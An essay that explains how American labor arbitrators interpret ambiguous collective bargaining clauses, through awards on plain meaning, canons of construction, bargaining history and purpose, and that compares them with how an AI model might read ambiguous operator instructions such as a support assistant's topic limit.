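# What labor arbitrators' rules for ambiguous agreements teach about how AI should read instructions

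## Ambiguous agreements and ambiguous instructions

Labor arbitration is a private way to settle disputes between an employer and a union. The two sides sign a collective bargaining agreement, the written contract that governs pay, hours and working conditions. In it they usually promise to take disputes about its meaning to a neutral person, the arbitrator, instead of a court. Much of an arbitrator's work is deciding what unclear clauses mean, and American arbitrators have done this for about a century.

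An AI model has a similar job when its instructions fit more than one reading. Suppose a company gives a customer-service model a few lines of standing instructions, and a customer asks for something they don't clearly allow or forbid. The model has to choose a reading, ask a question or decline. Arbitrators have long argued over how much to rely on an agreement's words, the parties' purposes and their past conduct. A model can often use the same kinds of evidence, although it usually gets only one side's account and has to answer within seconds.

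### From grievance to award

A dispute begins as a grievance, a formal complaint that someone has broken the agreement. The Pennsylvania Office of Administration's *Grievances & Arbitration* lists a misapplied provision, improper discipline and a wrongly classified job among the grounds for a grievance under the state's agreements with its workers.

Most grievances then go through a series of steps. In Bloomberg Law's *The 5 step workplace grievance process*, the employee and a steward, who represents the union on the shop floor, first talk to the immediate supervisor. If that fails, the steward usually puts the complaint in writing, and it goes through higher levels of management until full-time union officers meet with the top of the company. Some contracts add a mediator, who can suggest a settlement but cannot impose one. After that, the union, not the employee, decides whether to go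 to arbitration. People who know the workplace have therefore already tried and failed to settle most of the cases that reach an arbitrator, which is one reason to be careful about treating those cases as typical.

The employer and union choose the arbitrator together. The arbitrator holds a hearing and issues a final and binding written decision, called an award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Labor Arbitration Explained*. *The Law of Arbitration*, by the law professor Theodore St. Antoine (1997), estimated that there were about 70,000 arbitrations a year in the United States. Less than 5 percent were interest arbitrations, in which the arbitrator sets the terms of a new contract. No more than about 1.5 percent of all arbitrations led to any court proceeding, so in practice the arbitrator's reading of a clause was nearly always final.

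An award normally comes with an opinion that sets out the facts and the reasons. According to *The Common Law of the Workplace* (St. Antoine, 2005), a handbook by members of the National Academy of Arbitrators, an award without an opinion still has legal force, but both sides expect one because they have to go on living under the clause. If the employer broke the agreement, the arbitrator tries to put everyone where they would have been if the employer had kept to it, typically by ordering back pay. In a dispute over meaning, the burden of proof usually falls on the union because it is usually the side claiming a breach. It must show that its reading is more likely than not the right one, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

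Arbitrators do not have to follow earlier awards the way a lower court must follow a higher one. An arbitrator's authority comes from one contract, whose parties chose that arbitrator's judgment and nobody else's. In practice, the weight of an earlier award depends on whether it involved the same employer and union. If they renew a clause unchanged after an arbitrator has interpreted it, later arbitrators treat that interpretation as part of the agreement. Arbitrators also defer to an award made during the current agreement, but may depart from it if convinced it was wrong. Awards between other employers and unions serve only as argument. In some industries, including steel and aluminum, the parties have kept permanent arbitrators and have often treated those arbitrators' past awards as binding.

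Arbitration awards are private, and an arbitrator needs the parties' permission to publish one. The arbitrator may tell them that failing to object within 30 days counts as consent. According to the handbook, some arbitrators never ask because they regard the case as the parties' own business, while others think collective bargaining needs a body of decisions that people can look up. The American Arbitration Association publishes summaries of some awards, and commercial publishers print full ones in numbered series, chiefly *Labor Arbitration Reports*, which lawyers cite as "LA". Finding out whether the published awards resemble the unpublished ones requires statistics.

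Several major industries accepted labor arbitration around the start of the twentieth century, when courts would not order anyone to keep a promise to arbitrate. That began to change in the 1920s. Historians disagree about how common labor arbitration was before the Second World War, but they agree that the war spread it. When an employer and a union could not agree on a contract, the National War Labor Board imposed one, and it almost always insisted on arbitration as the last step of the grievance procedure. By 1944, St. Antoine notes, 73 percent of the agreements on file at the Bureau of Labor Statistics had an arbitration clause, and by the early 1980s more than 95 percent did. The printed record grew too. *Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements*, written in 1961 by the Detroit lawyer Richard Mittenthal, cites a 1948 award that was already in the tenth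 volume of *Labor Arbitration Reports*.

### Why agreements are unclear

Mittenthal blamed the ambiguity of collective bargaining agreements partly on the English language but mostly on the nature of the document. An agreement has to govern many people, in a business that runs continuously, for years. No negotiator can foresee everything, so the two sides often settle an issue with a general formula. The agreement covers complicated subjects, yet it has to be simple enough for employees and supervisors to follow. Some of the people who write it also have little drafting experience.

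Mittenthal's remaining cause of ambiguity is more deliberate. The two sides must eventually sign something or face a strike or a lockout, so they put off some disagreements, either by ignoring them or by agreeing on words vague enough to leave the issue open. An arbitrator who later asks what the parties meant by such a clause may be looking for a shared meaning that never existed.

A company that writes instructions for an AI model has most of these problems. It cannot foresee what people will ask, it wants the text short, and the author may be a product manager who has only an afternoon to write it. A team that cannot agree on a policy can also write a vague line and move on, even without the threat of a strike.

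### How instructions reach a model

Several parties write the text that governs a model's answer. The company that develops the model writes general rules and trains the model on them. *Claude's Constitution*, for example, is a long description of the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The operator, the company or developer that deploys the model in a product, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. The user is the person who then talks to the model. The model receives the system prompt and the user's messages as one sequence of text, with markers that show who wrote which part. The user normally cannot see the system prompt, and the operator is normally not there to explain it.

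AI companies rank the parties who instruct a model. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which uses the word "developers" for what this report calls operators. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI calls this ranking the Chain of Command, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. Operators have a good deal of room under it because most of the Spec's rules are defaults that developers and users can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

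A ranking of whose instructions take priority helps when an operator and a user want incompatible things, but it helps much less when the instruction that takes priority is ambiguous.

### Four ways for a text to be unclear

Under the arbitrators' handbook, a contract is ambiguous if it is "reasonably susceptible to more than one meaning." Several different problems can make a contract ambiguous in this sense, and they need different remedies.

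Sometimes a word has two meanings. In the transportation industry, "deadheading" refers to trucks or buses returning to the terminal empty, while in ordinary speech, as St. Antoine's handbook points out, it can refer to an employee passed over for promotion. Similarly, a user might ask an AI assistant to set up a "biweekly" meeting, which can mean twice a week or every two weeks. In cases like these, the writer almost certainly had one meaning in mind, and one more fact about the writer would show which.

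A vague standard is harder, because there may be no intended answer to find. Most agreements let the employer discipline or fire people only for "just cause", and they rarely define it. Mittenthal thought that no definition could cover every case that might arise during the contract, so the meaning has to develop case by case. An operator who tells a model to "pass serious complaints to a human agent" has set a similarly vague standard. Everyone will agree that a complaint of injury is serious and that a complaint about an ugly logo isn't, but the operator has probably never thought about most complaints in between.

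Sometimes an agreement has a gap, meaning it doesn't address the point at all. If an agreement has rules on seniority and a grievance procedure but doesn't mention the grounds for firing someone, most arbitrators would infer a requirement of just cause, according to the handbook. But the parties may have left something out on purpose, and often the right conclusion is that a silent contract leaves management free to act. An arbitrator therefore has to decide whether there is a gap before filling it. The same problem can arise with an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as running commands or editing files. A programmer might tell the agent to make the failing tests pass without saying whether it may change the tests. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in cases like this, which a model's instructions "don't explicitly address".

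Finally, two clauses can each be clear and still conflict. The contract in *Warrior & Gulf*, a 1960 Supreme Court case, had one clause that sent "any local trouble of any kind" to arbitration and another that excluded matters "strictly a function of management." The union objected when the company hired outside contractors to do maintenance work. The dispute was local trouble, but hiring contractors was arguably a function of management. A model faces a similar conflict if a system prompt says "Always reply in English" near the top and "Match the customer's language" further down, and a customer writes in Spanish. The Chain of Command doesn't resolve this conflict, because both lines come from the same operator. Arbitrators generally treat a specific clause as an exception to a general one, but it is not obvious which line is more specific here.

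### Two examples to keep in mind

Mittenthal gives the example of an agreement that provides premium pay for "any work over eight hours in a day." An employee works the regular shift on Monday, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. On Tuesday, at a supervisor's request, the employee works from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. and claims overtime for the two hours before 8 a.m.

The employer argues that "day" means a calendar day, so the employee worked eight hours on Monday and eight on Tuesday, and the company owes no overtime. The union argues that "day" means a work day, the 24 hours that begin when the employee regularly starts work. Monday's work day would then run until 8 a.m. on Tuesday and include ten hours of work, eight on Monday and two early on Tuesday, so the company would owe two hours at the premium rate.

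Both are ordinary meanings of "day", and both can lead to odd results. If it means a calendar day, someone who works twelve hours straight from 8 p.m. on Monday gets no premium, because four of those hours fall on Monday and eight on Tuesday. If it means a work day, an employee can earn the premium without working more than eight hours at a stretch, as in this case.

In an invented example, a company that sells an online subscription uses a model as its support assistant, with this system prompt: "Answer questions about billing, refunds and account access only." A user says they are about to cancel and asks how to export their data first.

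Exporting data is neither billing nor a refund. It might count as account access if that phrase covers retrieving what is in the account, but it might not if the operator was thinking of lost passwords and locked logins. The word "only" shows that the operator wanted a limit, but not why. The operator may have wanted to stop people from using a support assistant to write their homework, in which case an answer about exporting does no harm. Or it may have had no reliable documentation on exports and wanted its technical staff to handle those questions. The stakes are also uneven, since a user who gets no help may cancel anyway and lose the data, while one who gets wrong instructions may lose it believing that it is safe. The model can ask the user a question, but the user does not know what the operator meant.

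Arbitrators of every school agree that they should carry out what the parties intended, but they disagree about which evidence of that intent to trust. Their awards show three approaches. Under literalism, arbitrators resolve the dispute by the ordinary meaning of the words, without evidence from outside the text. Under intent reconstruction, they use purpose, context and drafting history to find the reading that best fits what the parties were trying to achieve. The third approach relies on course of dealing, which is how the parties behaved toward each other before the dispute. In labor arbitration, this takes the form of past practice, a clear, repeated and mutually accepted way of doing things in a workplace.

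## Awards that follow the words

A literalist applies the words even when one side insists that nobody meant them to cover the case. Jacobs (2024), in *What's This Mean?*, a Minnesota arbitrator's guide to interpreting labor agreements, describes a case from the Greenway Coleraine schools. The district had agreed to pay employees for unused sick leave, up to $5,000, if they were "not using the family plan" for health insurance after retirement. Two retirees claimed the money. One had never joined the family plan because a spouse's employer already covered the family. The other had a spouse who also worked for the district and carried the family insurance. The district argued that it had never meant the clause for people like them. Jacobs upheld the grievance, finding that the clause had one condition, which both retirees met, and no other exclusions.

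### The plain meaning rule

Awards like this one rest on the plain meaning rule, under which outside evidence, such as a negotiator's notes or testimony about how the parties have behaved, may not contradict words that are clear on their face. St. Antoine quotes a stark statement of the rule from a 1985 award involving Safeway Stores: if the contract is clear, "logic and equity will be cast aside, regardless of the result."

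Supporters of the rule value its predictability because a supervisor or steward can work out what the company owes by reading the agreement, without reconstructing the negotiations. They also think it respects the bargain, since both sides signed the words, not each other's private understanding of them. Even arbitrators who do look at negotiations partly agree. Jacobs counts what one side told the other, but not what a union told its members or what managers told their board.

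The rule also limits the arbitrator. Agreements commonly forbid arbitrators to add to or change the text. The National Academy of Arbitrators quotes the Supreme Court's holding that an arbitrator "may not ignore the plain language of the contract." In *Arco Polymers, Inc. v. Local 8-74* (1981), a federal district court in Pennsylvania required any departure from plain meaning to be supported by the agreement itself or by past practice. Arbitrators still disagree about how far practice can override clear words.

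The standard objection is that nobody can tell whether words are clear without knowing something about the circumstances. Arthur Corbin, a contracts scholar, and Roger Traynor, a chief justice of California's Supreme Court, argued this, and many arbitrators follow them. A Supervalu Stores agreement provided that holidays "shall be observed and paid for at the straight time rate." That looks clear until an employee works nine hours on a holiday and asks for overtime for the ninth. The arbitrator granted it. At Greenway Coleraine, both sides told Jacobs that the clause was clear, but they read it in opposite ways.

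Sylvester Garrett's *Contract Interpretation; Part I* went further, arguing that strict rules of this kind conflict with the basic function of grievance arbitration. According to St. Antoine, most arbitrators probably accept that they need at least some information about the circumstances, but many would still refuse to let it contradict the surface meaning. So in practice they disagree mostly about how much context to consider before deciding that a clause is clear.

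### Reading a word in its agreement

If the words are unclear, an arbitrator who wants to stay with the text can turn to the canons, which are rules of thumb for choosing between possible readings. Most are much older than labor arbitration. St. Antoine reports that arbitrators generally do not give them great weight. *Stewards Corner* (2025), a United Steelworkers newsletter for shop stewards, describes them as something an arbitrator applies after other evidence of intent has failed.

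Under the most basic canon, arbitrators give words their ordinary meaning. Jacobs mentions a sick-leave case in which "illness" did not cover being drunk, because people do not normally use the word that way. Arbitrators make exceptions for technical terms, which they read as the trade does, and for ordinary words that the parties gave a special meaning. They sometimes consult a dictionary, but a dictionary often lists both sides' meanings.

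Arbitrators also read the agreement as a whole and presume that a word has the same meaning wherever it appears. Hornberger, in *Decision and Award*, relied on this presumption in a 2013 dispute over holiday pay. The employees worked twelve-hour shifts in rotating teams. If an employee was "scheduled to work on a holiday" and the plant did not run, the company owed twelve hours of holiday pay. Otherwise it owed eight. The plant closed on January 2, 2012, and on November 15, the opening day of hunting season. Each time, the company left everyone off the work schedule it had posted the Thursday before. The union argued that "scheduled" meant belonging to the team whose turn it was to work, while the company argued that it meant being on the posted schedule.

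Hornberger reviewed the proposals the two sides had exchanged and heard negotiators who remembered them differently, but found no shared meaning. Hornberger then relied on the rest of the agreement to decide the case. Another article used "schedule" for the Thursday posting. Hornberger also thought the union's reading would deny any holiday pay to people from other teams if the company called them in. That second point looks doubtful, since the clause gave eight hours to anyone who was not scheduled, but the first was good evidence by itself. The union lost, and Hornberger called the clause "clear and unambiguous," though only after pages of bargaining history.

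Arbitrators presume that a word has the same meaning throughout an agreement unless clear evidence shows that the parties used it in two senses. Likewise, different words probably mean different things. The Eden Prairie schools paid overtime for "work performed" beyond 40 hours a week, while other sections of the agreement referred to "hours paid." Jacobs therefore did not count a paid holiday toward the 40 hours.

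Sometimes the next sentence gives enough context to resolve an ambiguity. Kemps Foods needed the union's consent for "any change to" a schedule of four ten-hour days. When the company wanted to move one department off that schedule, the union argued that this was such a change. But the clause went on to cover what happens if the company wants to introduce the schedule. Jacobs therefore read "to" as "into," so the company needed consent only to move employees onto the schedule. That reading also fitted how the parties had first adopted it, and Jacobs let the company go ahead.

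Under another canon, every clause must have some effect. One vacation clause in the city of Austin, Minnesota's agreement gave an employee hired in September a week's vacation on the following January 1. A second clause gave employees two weeks after a year of service, with the extra week credited on their anniversary. The city argued that the clauses cancelled each other out and left nothing to arbitrate. Jacobs instead applied the first clause to an employee's initial credit and the second to every later week.

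Sometimes no such reading exists. The Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), which reviews awards involving federal agencies, describes a case in which an arbitrator found an article on bargaining "internally inconsistent." The arbitrator then consulted outside evidence, including the older agreement the parties had copied some of the wording from.

Arbitrators treat a specific clause as an exception to a general one on the theory that the parties would have said so if they had thought to. Progress Castings had a general right to "adjust the standard work week to meet the needs of the business," but a side letter let employees hired before June 1998 choose eight-hour or ten-hour shifts. Jacobs held that those employees kept the choice. A competing rule favors whichever clause the parties added later, so a newer general clause may override an older specific one.

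### Lists

When the parties list some members of a class, arbitrators presume they meant to leave out the rest. SICO America converted some of its employees' vacation and holiday benefits into paid sick time to comply with a Minnesota law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025), arbitrator Joseph Daly ruled against the company, partly because the agreement had articles on vacation and holidays but none on paid sick leave.

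Evidence that the list was incomplete defeats this presumption. An agreement at Michigan Family Resources guaranteed union members the same payments "from the federal funding source" as other employees, but did not mention raises from other sources. The employer then gave its non-union staff a larger cost-of-living raise. According to the federal appeals court ruling in the case, the Sixth Circuit's *Mich. Family Resources v. Serv. Employees Int'l Union Local 517M*, the arbitrator found the clause unclear, noted that the employer had given everyone the same increase both before and after signing the agreement, and ruled for the union.

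A general phrase in a list covers only things of the same kind as the specific items. In 1990 a Border Patrol pilot landed a helicopter to help a colleague, then crashed it while taking off again. The agency suspended the pilot for five days for an offense that its schedule of penalties defined as "loafing, wasting time, sleeping on the job, or inattention to duty." The arbitrator accepted that there was enough evidence of pilot error but cancelled the suspension, reasoning that "inattention to duty" had to be something like loafing or sleeping, and a flying mistake was not.

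The FLRA set the award aside without rejecting the canon. It objected that the agreement required "just and sufficient cause" for a suspension, and the arbitrator's own findings amounted to that. Having found good cause under the agreement, the arbitrator could not avoid the result by reading a list in another document narrowly.

The meaning of a word can also depend on the words around it. A hog-packing plant guaranteed its full-time employees 36 hours' pay a week, with an exception for causes beyond its control "such as Acts of God, stoppages of work by any union, fire, flood" or an emergency that damaged equipment. When floods reduced the supply of hogs, the company refused to pay the guarantee. USW reports that the arbitrator thought the exception concerned damage to the plant's own operations, not to its supply chain, and added that the company could have bought enough hogs by paying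 more. Someone who considered only the word "flood" might well have ruled for the company.

In another case, an agreement made seniority decisive in "layoff, promotion, transfer, and other adjustments of personnel." The union argued that this covered overtime assignments. The arbitrator disagreed, because overtime seemed more like a benefit than a change in someone's job. USW uses the case to illustrate the canon about neighboring words. It fits the canon about general phrases just as well, and St. Antoine notes that the two overlap. Jacobs thinks arbitrators seldom rely on neighboring words. They have little reason to if the parties made clear in negotiations what a term covered.

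### Absurd results and careless drafters

Arbitrators prefer a reading with a sensible result to one with a harsh or absurd result. In a Postal Service case, the union wanted payment because the service had used career employees instead of temporary ones on a holiday. But the service had mistakenly hired the temporary employees too early and had already laid them off. Arbitrator Jacobs thought it would be absurd to enforce one part of the agreement by prolonging a violation of another.

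This canon does not free a party from a bad bargain. St. Francis Regional Medical Center agreed to pay "all employees" a weekend bonus, then objected to paying it to casual staff, most of whom worked only on weekends. The agreement defined casual staff as employees, and the union had threatened to walk out of the negotiations over this point. Jacobs found the result a bit odd, but not absurd enough to override words the employer had knowingly signed.

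As a last resort, some arbitrators read an unclear clause against the side that drafted it. AFGE Council 222's *Plain Language Contract Interpretation Standard*, a short statement from a federal employees' union, defends the practice on the grounds that it gives drafters a reason to write carefully and disclose what they mean, and makes the party at fault bear the consequences of a failure. The union cites two 1985 awards for the rule, one involving the Sauk Rapids schools and the other Mesker Industries. Critics reply that both sides usually write labor agreements together.

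Hornberger's case shows how hard it can be to identify a drafter. The company had proposed paying twelve hours if an employee's "shift" fell on a holiday. The union rejected that and went back to "scheduled." The company then wrote the sentence that went into the agreement, and the union accepted it as "Company's language." Each side could blame the other for the word. Hornberger held the union's choice of "scheduled" against it as evidence of what the parties had agreed, and did not use the canon.

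A few minor canons also concern results. Arbitrators prefer a lawful reading to an unlawful one and try not to take away a right over a technicality. They also generally follow handwritten changes over printed text.

### Canons in conflict

No rule ranks the canons, and they can support opposite results. Hornberger's award ends with a small example. The agreement required the losing side to pay "all expenses necessarily incurred by the Arbitrator," and Hornberger had to decide whether that included the arbitrator's daily fee. A dictionary defined an expense as a cost of doing a job, and the standard billing form listed fees and expenses separately. So the union, which had lost, paid the expenses, and the two sides split the fee.

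But the same clause excluded the fees of the parties' representatives, witnesses and lawyers. If "expenses" never included fees, the parties would have had no reason to exclude these fees. The clause also required the arbitrator to decide who would pay "the costs and fees." The canon that every word must have effect therefore favored making the union pay everything. Hornberger called the language unambiguous and did not discuss this argument.

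Arbitrators have also disagreed about the phrase "all employees." The St. Francis award applied its full ordinary meaning. In a 1984 award involving Circle Steel, the arbitrator decided that the phrase did not necessarily entitle part-time employees to full-time benefits. Ordinary meaning supports the first result, while context and a sensible outcome can support the second. At St. Francis, the definition of an employee and the argument at the bargaining table made the choice easy. Arbitrators often choose between canons by asking which result fits what else they know about the parties. An opinion that cites many canons may therefore depend on evidence that a strict literalist would have excluded.

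### Friday pay at a weapons plant

In *Award of the Arbitrator*, Areheart (2023) decided a dispute at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. CNS, the contractor that runs the plant, had about 1,600 people building a uranium processing facility there. From September 2022 they worked ten hours a day from Monday to Thursday and eight on Friday. In three weeks that winter, they had Monday off for a holiday and worked Tuesday through Friday. CNS paid time and a half for those Fridays, but the unions wanted double time.

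The agreement gave double time for work on Sundays and holidays. It also let the employer use Friday as a make-up day, at the normal rate, if something beyond the employer's control had stopped work earlier in the week. Under a 2002 interpretation printed with the agreement, holidays are not beyond the employer's control, so a contractor could not take Monday off as a holiday and then schedule Friday "as a make-up day at straight time."

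The unions relied on that sentence and on a July 2022 award in which the arbitrator Kitty Grubb had used it to give 25 new employees double time for a Friday of training in the week of Labor Day. They argued that the text was clear, so Areheart should ignore past practice. CNS replied that the agreement gave double time only to people who actually worked on a Sunday or a holiday, and that past practice supported its reading if the text was unclear.

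Areheart first decided that Grubb's award did not settle the matter. Grubb had believed that other employees received double time for the same Friday, but they had received time and a half. Grubb had also treated that Friday as a make-up day, but the Fridays in the new case were part of a regular schedule.

Areheart then looked at the text and could not find either side's rate in it. The sentence about make-up days did not apply to regular Fridays, so it did not support double time. Time and a half had no basis either, because the employees had worked only 30 hours by Thursday night and had not reached the overtime thresholds. Areheart leaned toward straight time on the words alone, though neither side was asking for it, but found the agreement ambiguous and looked at outside evidence.

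Most of that evidence came from the unions' own witness, Charlie Woody, who testified that employees who had a Monday holiday off and worked the Friday had historically received time and a half, and that nobody had filed a grievance about it. CNS had gone on paying that rate after Grubb's award, at first without complaint. Woody also said that other contractors had paid double time on such Fridays, but could not say whether their employees had the same schedule. Areheart concluded that the parties understood the rate to be time and a half, and denied the grievance. Areheart suggested that the parties could bargain over a list of hypothetical weeks if they wanted something else.

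Two arbitrators had therefore found support for three different rates in one agreement and its history. Areheart's first reading of the text would have surprised everyone who worked under the agreement. Still, the literal text alone was nearly enough to settle the only question, which was whether CNS owed double time. Even the sentence the unions relied on prohibited straight time for a make-up day, and CNS had paid more than that.

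### The overtime clause and the data export

Neither ordinary meaning nor the canon against absurd results settles whether "day" in Mittenthal's overtime clause means a calendar day or a work day. The rest of the agreement might help. Suppose it said, much as the Y-12 agreement does, that a "work day" starts with the day shift and lasts 24 hours. The union would argue that this defines "day" throughout, so the company owes two hours of overtime. The company would answer that the parties must have meant different things, because they wrote "work day" in one place and "day" in the other. If nothing else in the text favors either side, a strict literalist has no basis for choosing, and the union loses because it has the burden of proof.

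The support assistant's instruction was "Answer questions about billing, refunds and account access only." Without "only," a reader might take the three subjects as examples, and excluding others would require the presumption about lists. The word "only" excludes other subjects expressly, but it doesn't show where account access ends. The ordinary meaning of "account access" could cover the export, while the neighboring words, "billing" and "refunds," suggest something more administrative. A literalist would probably decline to explain the export, though without much confidence.

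The canon of reading ambiguous text against its drafter would favor the customer. The usual objection, that both parties drafted the text, does not apply because the operator wrote the instruction alone. But the customer has never seen the instruction or relied on it, so it is hard to see what unfairness the canon would prevent.

A purely literal assistant has advantages for the operator. It does not make up export steps that nobody has documented or assume that the operator would bend the rule to keep a customer. The operator can predict most of its refusals from the prompt and can correct a bad one by adding "and data export" to the prompt.

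An assistant that stops at the word "export" also makes mistakes that a human support worker would not. It could not tell the customer which team handles exports, since that is an answer about exporting. The customer might get a full answer by asking how to "access my account data" instead, although the need and the risk of wrong instructions would be the same. The assistant may also fail to mention how long the customer can still log in after cancelling, which is about account access on any reading and which the customer needs to know before the data disappears.

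## Awards that reconstruct what the parties intended

Arbitrators who reconstruct intent also start with the text, but they treat it as evidence of the parties' bargain, and other evidence of that bargain can override the text.

ASARCO, a copper company in Arizona and Texas, had a labor agreement that gave employees a bonus linked to the price of copper, worth as much as $8,000 a year, but only if they belonged to the pension plan. In 2011 the company and the union closed the pension plan to new employees. ASARCO then refused to pay new employees the bonus, as the agreement's wording allowed. After six days of evidence, the arbitrator found that neither side had noticed the link between the pension and the bonus when they made the change, according to a federal appeals court's 2018 opinion by Gettleman. The union said both sides had meant all employees to remain eligible for the bonus, and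 ASARCO offered no evidence to the contrary. The arbitrator rewrote the clause to include the new employees, even though the agreement forbade arbitrators to alter it. The court upheld the award over a dissent about the arbitrator's authority.

### Whose intent counts

St. Antoine notes that opposing parties who sign the same agreement rarely understand a term in exactly the same way, so arbitrators need a test for what the parties' "intent" means.

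Under the objective test, a clause means what a reasonable person in the parties' circumstances would take it to mean. Arbitrators tend to prefer this test because they can check the circumstances but not anyone's private thoughts. It works badly when both sides share an understanding that an outsider would not get from the words, as happened at ASARCO.

The subjective test starts from what each side meant. If they meant different things, the side that had no reason to know of the other's meaning wins, provided the other had reason to know of its meaning. So a negotiator who realizes that the other side has misread a clause and lets them sign anyway is bound by their reading.

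Jacobs goes a little further and presumes agreement when one side states its reading during bargaining and the other says nothing. In a 2009 case, Minnesota's Metropolitan Council told the Pipefitters union that it would pay the raise the union wanted, but had no more money and would cut hours to stay within its budget. The union understood this but did not believe it, because there was so much work to do. It accepted the raise and filed a grievance when the cuts came, and Jacobs ruled for the employer.

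Arbitrators applying either test will not enforce an intention that a party kept to itself, though some will accept a union's statements to its members as support for testimony about what the union told the employer.

If both sides are equally innocent or equally careless, the subjective test gives no answer, and in ordinary contract law the contract may fail. The classic example is an 1864 English case in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a shipment of cotton aboard the *Peerless* without knowing that two ships of that name were sailing from Bombay on different dates.

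Posner (1994), in *Colfax Envelope Corp. v. Local No. 458-3M*, explained why a labor agreement seldom fails in this way. Colfax, an envelope manufacturer, accepted a union's summary of changes to an agreement, including a line that set a crew of three for a four-color, 60-inch press. Colfax's presses were 78 inches wide and had needed at least four workers each. Its president read that line as covering presses 60 inches and wider. The union said it covered presses from 45 to 60 inches, and Colfax asked a court to declare that there was no contract.

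Posner refused because a reasonable person reading the summary would have seen that the union might mean something else. By signing, Colfax had gambled on persuading an arbitrator, and it could not back out just because it now seemed likely to lose. A concurring judge thought Colfax's reading was weak because if a 60-inch press needs three people, a smaller one probably needs no more than three, but a larger one might need more.

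### What happened at the table

The best evidence of intent is often an earlier version of the clause. The police agreement in Missoula, Montana, used to require a supervisor's approval for time off connected with a physical abilities test. In the next round of bargaining, the parties deleted that requirement in exchange for other provisions, but kept it for other kinds of leave. The negotiators also discussed what the deletion meant. Jacobs ruled in 2021 that officers no longer needed approval, and thought the result would very likely have been different without the bargaining history. Someone who saw only the new agreement would have found no rule about approval for this leave, and might have assumed that the general practice applied.

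Statements made during negotiations can also show that the parties left something out on purpose. The state of Iowa agreed to study whether it was paying a group of employees correctly, but the agreement did not mention acting on the results, and the state had said during the negotiations that it had no money for a raise. The study rated the employees' job higher than before, and the union filed a grievance when their pay did not go up. Jacobs denied the grievance in 2009, relying on both the missing language and the state's warning. Without the warning, the union could have argued that the state would not have agreed to a pay study it intended to ignore.

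Testimony about negotiations is less reliable than drafts and notes from the time. In the holiday-pay dispute over the word "scheduled", negotiators gave Hornberger different accounts of the same meetings. Arbitrators count offers that the parties made while writing the agreement as evidence, but they usually disregard later offers to settle the grievance. A party may offer to settle to save money, and parties would stop making such offers if an arbitrator might treat them as admissions.

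### Proposals that a party withdrew

Arbitrators broadly agree that a party should not win in arbitration what it failed to win in negotiation. Suppose a union proposes double time for Saturdays, drops the proposal, and later claims that an existing clause guarantees that pay. The employer will argue that the union would not have bargained for something it already had.

The union may have a good answer. People often propose clearer wording for a right they believe they already have, to avoid a later argument. They may then withdraw the proposal because the other side says it is unnecessary, or because they would rather use their bargaining power on something else and rely on the old wording. So a party may make and then withdraw the proposal whether or not it has the right.

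St. Antoine recognizes an exception if a party only wanted to clarify something already implicit in the agreement. But to apply the exception, the arbitrator first has to decide whether the right was implicit, which is the question the withdrawn proposal was supposed to help answer. The inference from a withdrawn proposal is much stronger with evidence of why the party withdrew it, such as a note recording that the employer refused to pay double time on any Saturday.

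Jacobs is less forgiving and warns negotiators that withdrawing a "clarification" may strengthen the case against them. If arbitrators apply this strictly, negotiators have a reason to leave unclear clauses alone, because a failed attempt to fix one leaves them worse off than saying nothing.

The same inference can count against a party that wanted to change a clause. At Hickory Tech, the company had to post employees' schedules two weeks at a time. The union claimed that the company owed premium pay if it then changed a shift. The union argued that the company's own proposals for more flexible scheduling and fewer premium payments would have been pointless if it already had that freedom. Jacobs denied the grievance on other grounds in 2008, so the award does not show how much weight the argument carried.

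### Purpose and industry usage

If nobody can say what the parties meant by a clause, an arbitrator may ask what it was for. According to St. Antoine, arbitrators generally treat purpose as a second choice, because negotiators have many purposes and it is easy to pick the wrong one.

Garth (1990), in *NCR Corporation v. the International Association of Machinists*, describes an award that relied heavily on purpose. NCR's agreement let it "subcontract work as deemed necessary or desirable." In 1986 the company fell behind on welding and brake work and brought in temporary workers from an agency, eventually 24, who worked in NCR's plant alongside its employees. A literalist would probably have ruled for the company, and a federal trial judge later thought that "subcontract" was perfectly clear.

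The arbitrator disagreed, because another clause made the union the exclusive representative of all production and maintenance employees. If the company could fill their jobs with agency workers whenever it liked, it could undercut everything the union had negotiated for them. The arbitrator also looked at the negotiations, the parties' conduct and other awards, and concluded that the clause allowed subcontracting only for special or peripheral work, such as roofing or cleaning. The appeals court reinstated the award without deciding whether that reading was correct.

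The arbitrator's argument explains why the union would have wanted a limit, but less well why the company would have accepted one. The company presumably wanted the clause to keep its freedom to subcontract. An arbitrator who started from that purpose could have reached the opposite result, so the additional evidence about negotiations and usage was important.

Industry usage can help too, especially if several employers have signed the same agreement with one union. The party relying on a usage has to prove it, and even then it may not fit the particular workplace. Garrett (1985), in *The Interpretive Process*, recalled a dispute at an iron ore company that had copied a seniority clause from another company's agreement. The iron ore company had followed what looked like the plain meaning, while the other company had followed the opposite reading for years. Garrett was the arbitrator for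 both and ruled that the same words had different meanings in the two agreements. Copied wording is therefore weak evidence of a copied meaning, particularly if the borrowers did not know how the original parties used it.

### The rule against outside evidence

Most of the evidence in these cases comes from outside the agreement, and contract law's parol evidence rule seems to exclude much of it. The rule applies when the parties intended a document to be their final and complete agreement. Nothing they said or agreed to earlier, or said while signing, can then change it. If a manager promised free parking during negotiations but the final agreement does not mention parking, the union normally cannot enforce the promise.

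Unlike the plain meaning rule, the parol evidence rule depends on the document being complete, not on its words being clear. A complete document can still be unclear, so the rule allows evidence of what the words mean. It also allows evidence of fraud, a mistake, a genuine side agreement or a later change. St. Antoine concludes that almost any credible evidence can be admitted through one of these exceptions.

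Some lawyers and textbook writers wanted a much stricter rule. Garrett, a past president of the National Academy of Arbitrators who had chaired U.S. Steel's arbitration board for more than twenty years, encountered the strict version in a dispute over a wage clause. The company and union had agreed to let another arbitrator's decision on identical language settle the dispute. The company disliked that arbitrator's reasoning, so it refused to accept the decision and argued that the parol evidence rule prevented Garrett from hearing about the promise. On St. Antoine's account of the rule, this argument should have failed because the parties made the promise after negotiating the labor agreement.

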